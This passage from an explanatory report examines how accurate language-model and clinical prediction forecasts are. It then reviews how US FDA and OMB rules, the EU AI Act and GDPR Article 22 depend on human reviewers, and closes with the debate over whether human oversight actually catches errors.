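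The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Their 80% ranges contained 75% to 83% of the results for five of the six models, and 65% for GPT-5.1, the oldest. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. These coverage figures are rough because they come from only 36 papers.

Vivalt could match only about a tenth of the original 14,103 questions closely enough to a reported result, and she selected studies with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to predict. The models' training data might also have included some of the results, although the forecasts still beat the average of other papers after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best-predicted ones.

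Other work gives reasons for caution about unusual policies. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but much more difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. Policymakers often need to know about interactions, for example whether a scheme that worked in cities would work in villages.

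### From frequent questions to rare choices

Good calibration on past questions is evidence of good calibration on new ones only to the extent that the questions are alike. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Forecasters could find recent figures, and the situations had little time to change. A question about how a pension reform will affect poverty by 2050 has neither advantage.

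Forecasts are also less accurate further into the future. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that errors in US forecasts of Covid-19 deaths were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Newer AI systems may do better over such periods, but nobody can check until the outcomes are known, years from now.

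Forecasts of rare events take longer to check. Suppose one model puts the chance of a banking crisis at 5% a year and another puts it at 10%. Ten years would pass without a crisis 60% of the time if the first model were right and 35% of the time if the second were. A decade without a crisis would therefore favour the first model by odds of only 1.7 to 1, although the two forecasts could justify very different rules for banks.

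New policies can also create conditions that a model did not learn from. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested methods that use language models to predict people's behaviour from descriptions of a task. Under new conditions, the predictions could be very wrong and sometimes reversed a real relationship. The standard checks did not reveal these errors.

A record of short-range forecasts is still useful for ruling out bad forecasters. Analysts can also test a long-range claim by deriving early predictions from it. If a government expects a fuel tax to halve emissions from cars in 20 years, its model should be able to predict fuel sales in the first six months, and a large error would be a reason to doubt the 20-year forecast. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence, because drivers might cut a few trips right away but never buy a different car.

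Vivalt also suggests running trials where the AI forecasts are most uncertain and the answer could change a decision. A government would then use the forecasts to decide what to study, so a mistake would lead to a badly chosen trial rather than a failed national policy.

There seems to be no public record yet of a government basing a policy on a language model's forecast, or reporting how such forecasts turned out. British intelligence analysts have run an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, but its forecasters are civil servants.

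## Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many laws treat software that advises a person more leniently than software that makes the decision itself, because a person can reject a bad prediction. Some require only that a doctor be able to check the software's reasoning. In others, the treatment depends on how much weight people actually give the software's output.

### The US exemption for decision support

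In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The examples in the table come from the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| To be exempt, the software must | Meets the criterion | Fails it |
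|---|---|---|
| Not analyse images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Uses a radiologist's written findings | Reads the scan itself |
| Use accepted medical information | Uses a blood pressure reading | Uses genetic data of no established relevance |
| Support a health professional's judgement without directing it | Lists treatments in order of priority | Gives one specific diagnosis |
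| Let the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Identifies the guidelines and patient data behind its advice | Raises an alarm for sepsis |

Software has to meet all four criteria, so an AI system that reads mammograms is a device even if a radiologist checks every result.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what information the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the agency's example of a program that fails this criterion. The program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. But doctors can't tell which facts it took from the patient's record, which of those facts mattered most, or whether the training cases resembled their own patients.

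Software for urgent decisions is also not exempt, because clinicians have too little time to check it and are more prone to automation bias. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists sepsis alarms as devices for this reason. The current guidance would therefore not exempt an alarm like the Epic sepsis model's. But the guidance is not binding, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted that model before the FDA published the first final version in 2022.

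### What changed in 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a patient's risk of a disease, as a probability or a score, failed the third criterion. The FDA deleted that statement in January 2026, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The agency still does not say that risk scores meet the criterion, but it says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single output, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency could withdraw this concession later.

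One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted heart problems within the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device. The FDA does not say how far ahead a program must predict to qualify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency defines neither "time-critical" nor "clinically appropriate".

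A doctor can review the basis for a risk score and still miss that the score is badly calibrated. For example, a doctor could not have learned from one patient's record that the heart-risk model NICE Framingham overestimated risk. The FDA recommends describing the results of validation studies, which would help if those studies measured calibration. Gonzalez and Newberger, who welcome much of the revision, warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

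Physicians can miss the software's mistakes even when they have time to check. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, and their diagnoses got worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The physicians did not have the background information that the FDA recommends, so the trial is not a direct test of the exemption. But the FDA does not ask developers to test how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes, and says only that some developers may need to do usability testing.

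### Rules for US federal agencies

The White House budget office (OMB) applies a different test to AI that the government uses itself. Its April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* (2025), this means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects in areas such as health and safety. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists patient diagnosis and risk assessment among the health uses. It also counts AI that only informs or influences a decision, so a tool can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision.

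The law firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven requirements for such tools:

- testing before use
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- staff training
- human oversight
- a way for people to appeal
- feedback from the public and users

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them but must disclose the waiver.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found mixed results among the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its compliance for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and withdrew or retired four others. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published an update.

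Some agencies reclassified their tools as not high-impact, which freed the tools from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft assistants. These decisions may well have been correct, but each agency judges its own tools. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If such a tool ranked applicants, a manager could make every hiring decision without reading the applications at the bottom of the list.

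### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems instead of treating it as a way to avoid regulation. High-risk systems include much medical software and systems that help decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital or agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

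Making reviewers aware of an AI's limits may not do much to prevent mistakes. In the respiratory failure study, clinicians had to acknowledge that a withheld prediction did not rule out a disease, yet they still missed more treatments than they did without AI. Article 14 does not require developers to show that overseers catch a certain share of errors.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. If a system keeps learning after its release, developers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which its biased outputs distort what it learns. This could help in a case like the hypothetical cancer centre, where a model learned from deaths that its predictions had caused. But the duty may not apply if developers retrain the model themselves and release it as a new version.

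None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review names medical devices among those products. Public agencies will therefore generally have to comply before the makers of diagnostic software.

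The Act also has an exception for some stand-alone systems that do not "materially" influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work. It never applies to systems that profile individuals, so most personal risk scores would not qualify.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

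A company could try to avoid the article by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. In one case, a bank refused a loan to someone with a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general explanation and said that the decision was the bank's.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise a loan applicant might have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA, the German company that produced the score, would not have made the decision, and the bank would not know how the score worked.

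The court did not say how strong the influence must be. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The influence of scores is less clear in most of the public agencies studied so far. In Utah, for example, the decisions of judges who saw the PSA's recommendation matched it only slightly more often than those of judges who did not. EU law does not apply in Utah, but the comparison shows that counting how often people agree with a score can greatly overstate its influence. To measure that influence, an agency would need to compare decisions made with and without the score.

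*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that Article 22 does not cover most medical AI because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight may therefore protect patients from errors while weakening their right to an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling might help a patient whose doctors almost always followed a score, but it concerned contracts, so its effect on treatment decisions is uncertain.

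Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act, which include systems for emergency triage and for determining eligibility for public healthcare. Diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list.

### Whether the rules require calibration

None of these four sets of rules expressly requires anyone to measure, display or monitor calibration. Two guidelines for medical AI do address it.

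| Rule or guideline | What it asks for | Mentions calibration |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | A description of validation results and of gaps in the patient's data | No |
| OMB's minimum practices | Testing before use and monitoring afterwards | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Human oversight and a stated level of accuracy | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from solely automated decisions | No |
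| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | A published account of how well a prediction model performs | Yes |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Uncertainty estimates for users, among other good practices | Yes |

A regulator could still ask for calibration results when reviewing a particular product, and a developer could choose to report them. But the general wording allows a developer to report only the AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

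TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish studies of clinical prediction models. Under it, researchers should explain how they assessed calibration as well as discrimination, and report performance for important groups of patients. Because it is a reporting standard, a study can follow it fully and still describe a badly calibrated model. It also does not require hospitals to check the model later on their own patients.

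FUTURE-AI, a voluntary guideline, goes further by recommending calibrated uncertainty estimates that show users how much confidence to place in a result, and regular checks after a hospital starts using a tool. Experts from 50 countries agreed on its 30 recommendations for designing, testing and using medical AI.

### The dispute over human oversight

Supporters of human oversight can point to reviewers who improved on a model, such as Allegheny County's hotline workers and the judge in Dane County. Oversight also has purposes besides catching errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that a human may be there to take responsibility, explain a decision or treat the person affected with dignity. A family under investigation may reasonably want to speak to an official who can change the decision, even if the official is no more accurate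 than the software.

But these benefits depend on the reviewer having real power to disagree, and the Dutch benefits scandal shows that a person in the process can fail to protect anyone. Reviewers can also add errors of their own. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but wrongly overturns 45 of the 900 correct answers, the total rises to 105. Review reduces the number of errors only if

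share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct answers overturned × (1 − error rate)

A reviewer who overturns 5% of this software's correct answers would have to catch more than 45% of its errors to reduce the total number of errors. If the software were wrong in only 4% of cases, the same reviewer would increase the total even if they caught every error. Review might still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it adds.

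A reviewer who cannot catch an error may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, if a nurse dismisses a true sepsis alert after dozens of false ones and the patient dies, the nurse may be blamed instead of the managers who chose the alert threshold or the company that built the model.

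In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight gives agencies an excuse to adopt flawed tools. He proposed that before an agency puts an algorithm into use, it should have to justify using one at all and show that its form of oversight works.

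That would mean testing reviewers as well as software, for example by measuring how many planted errors the reviewers catch. Such tests are expensive, and people may be more alert in a test than after a year on the job. A strict requirement could also block tools that would improve on the unaided decisions of doctors and officials, who seldom have to pass a similar test.
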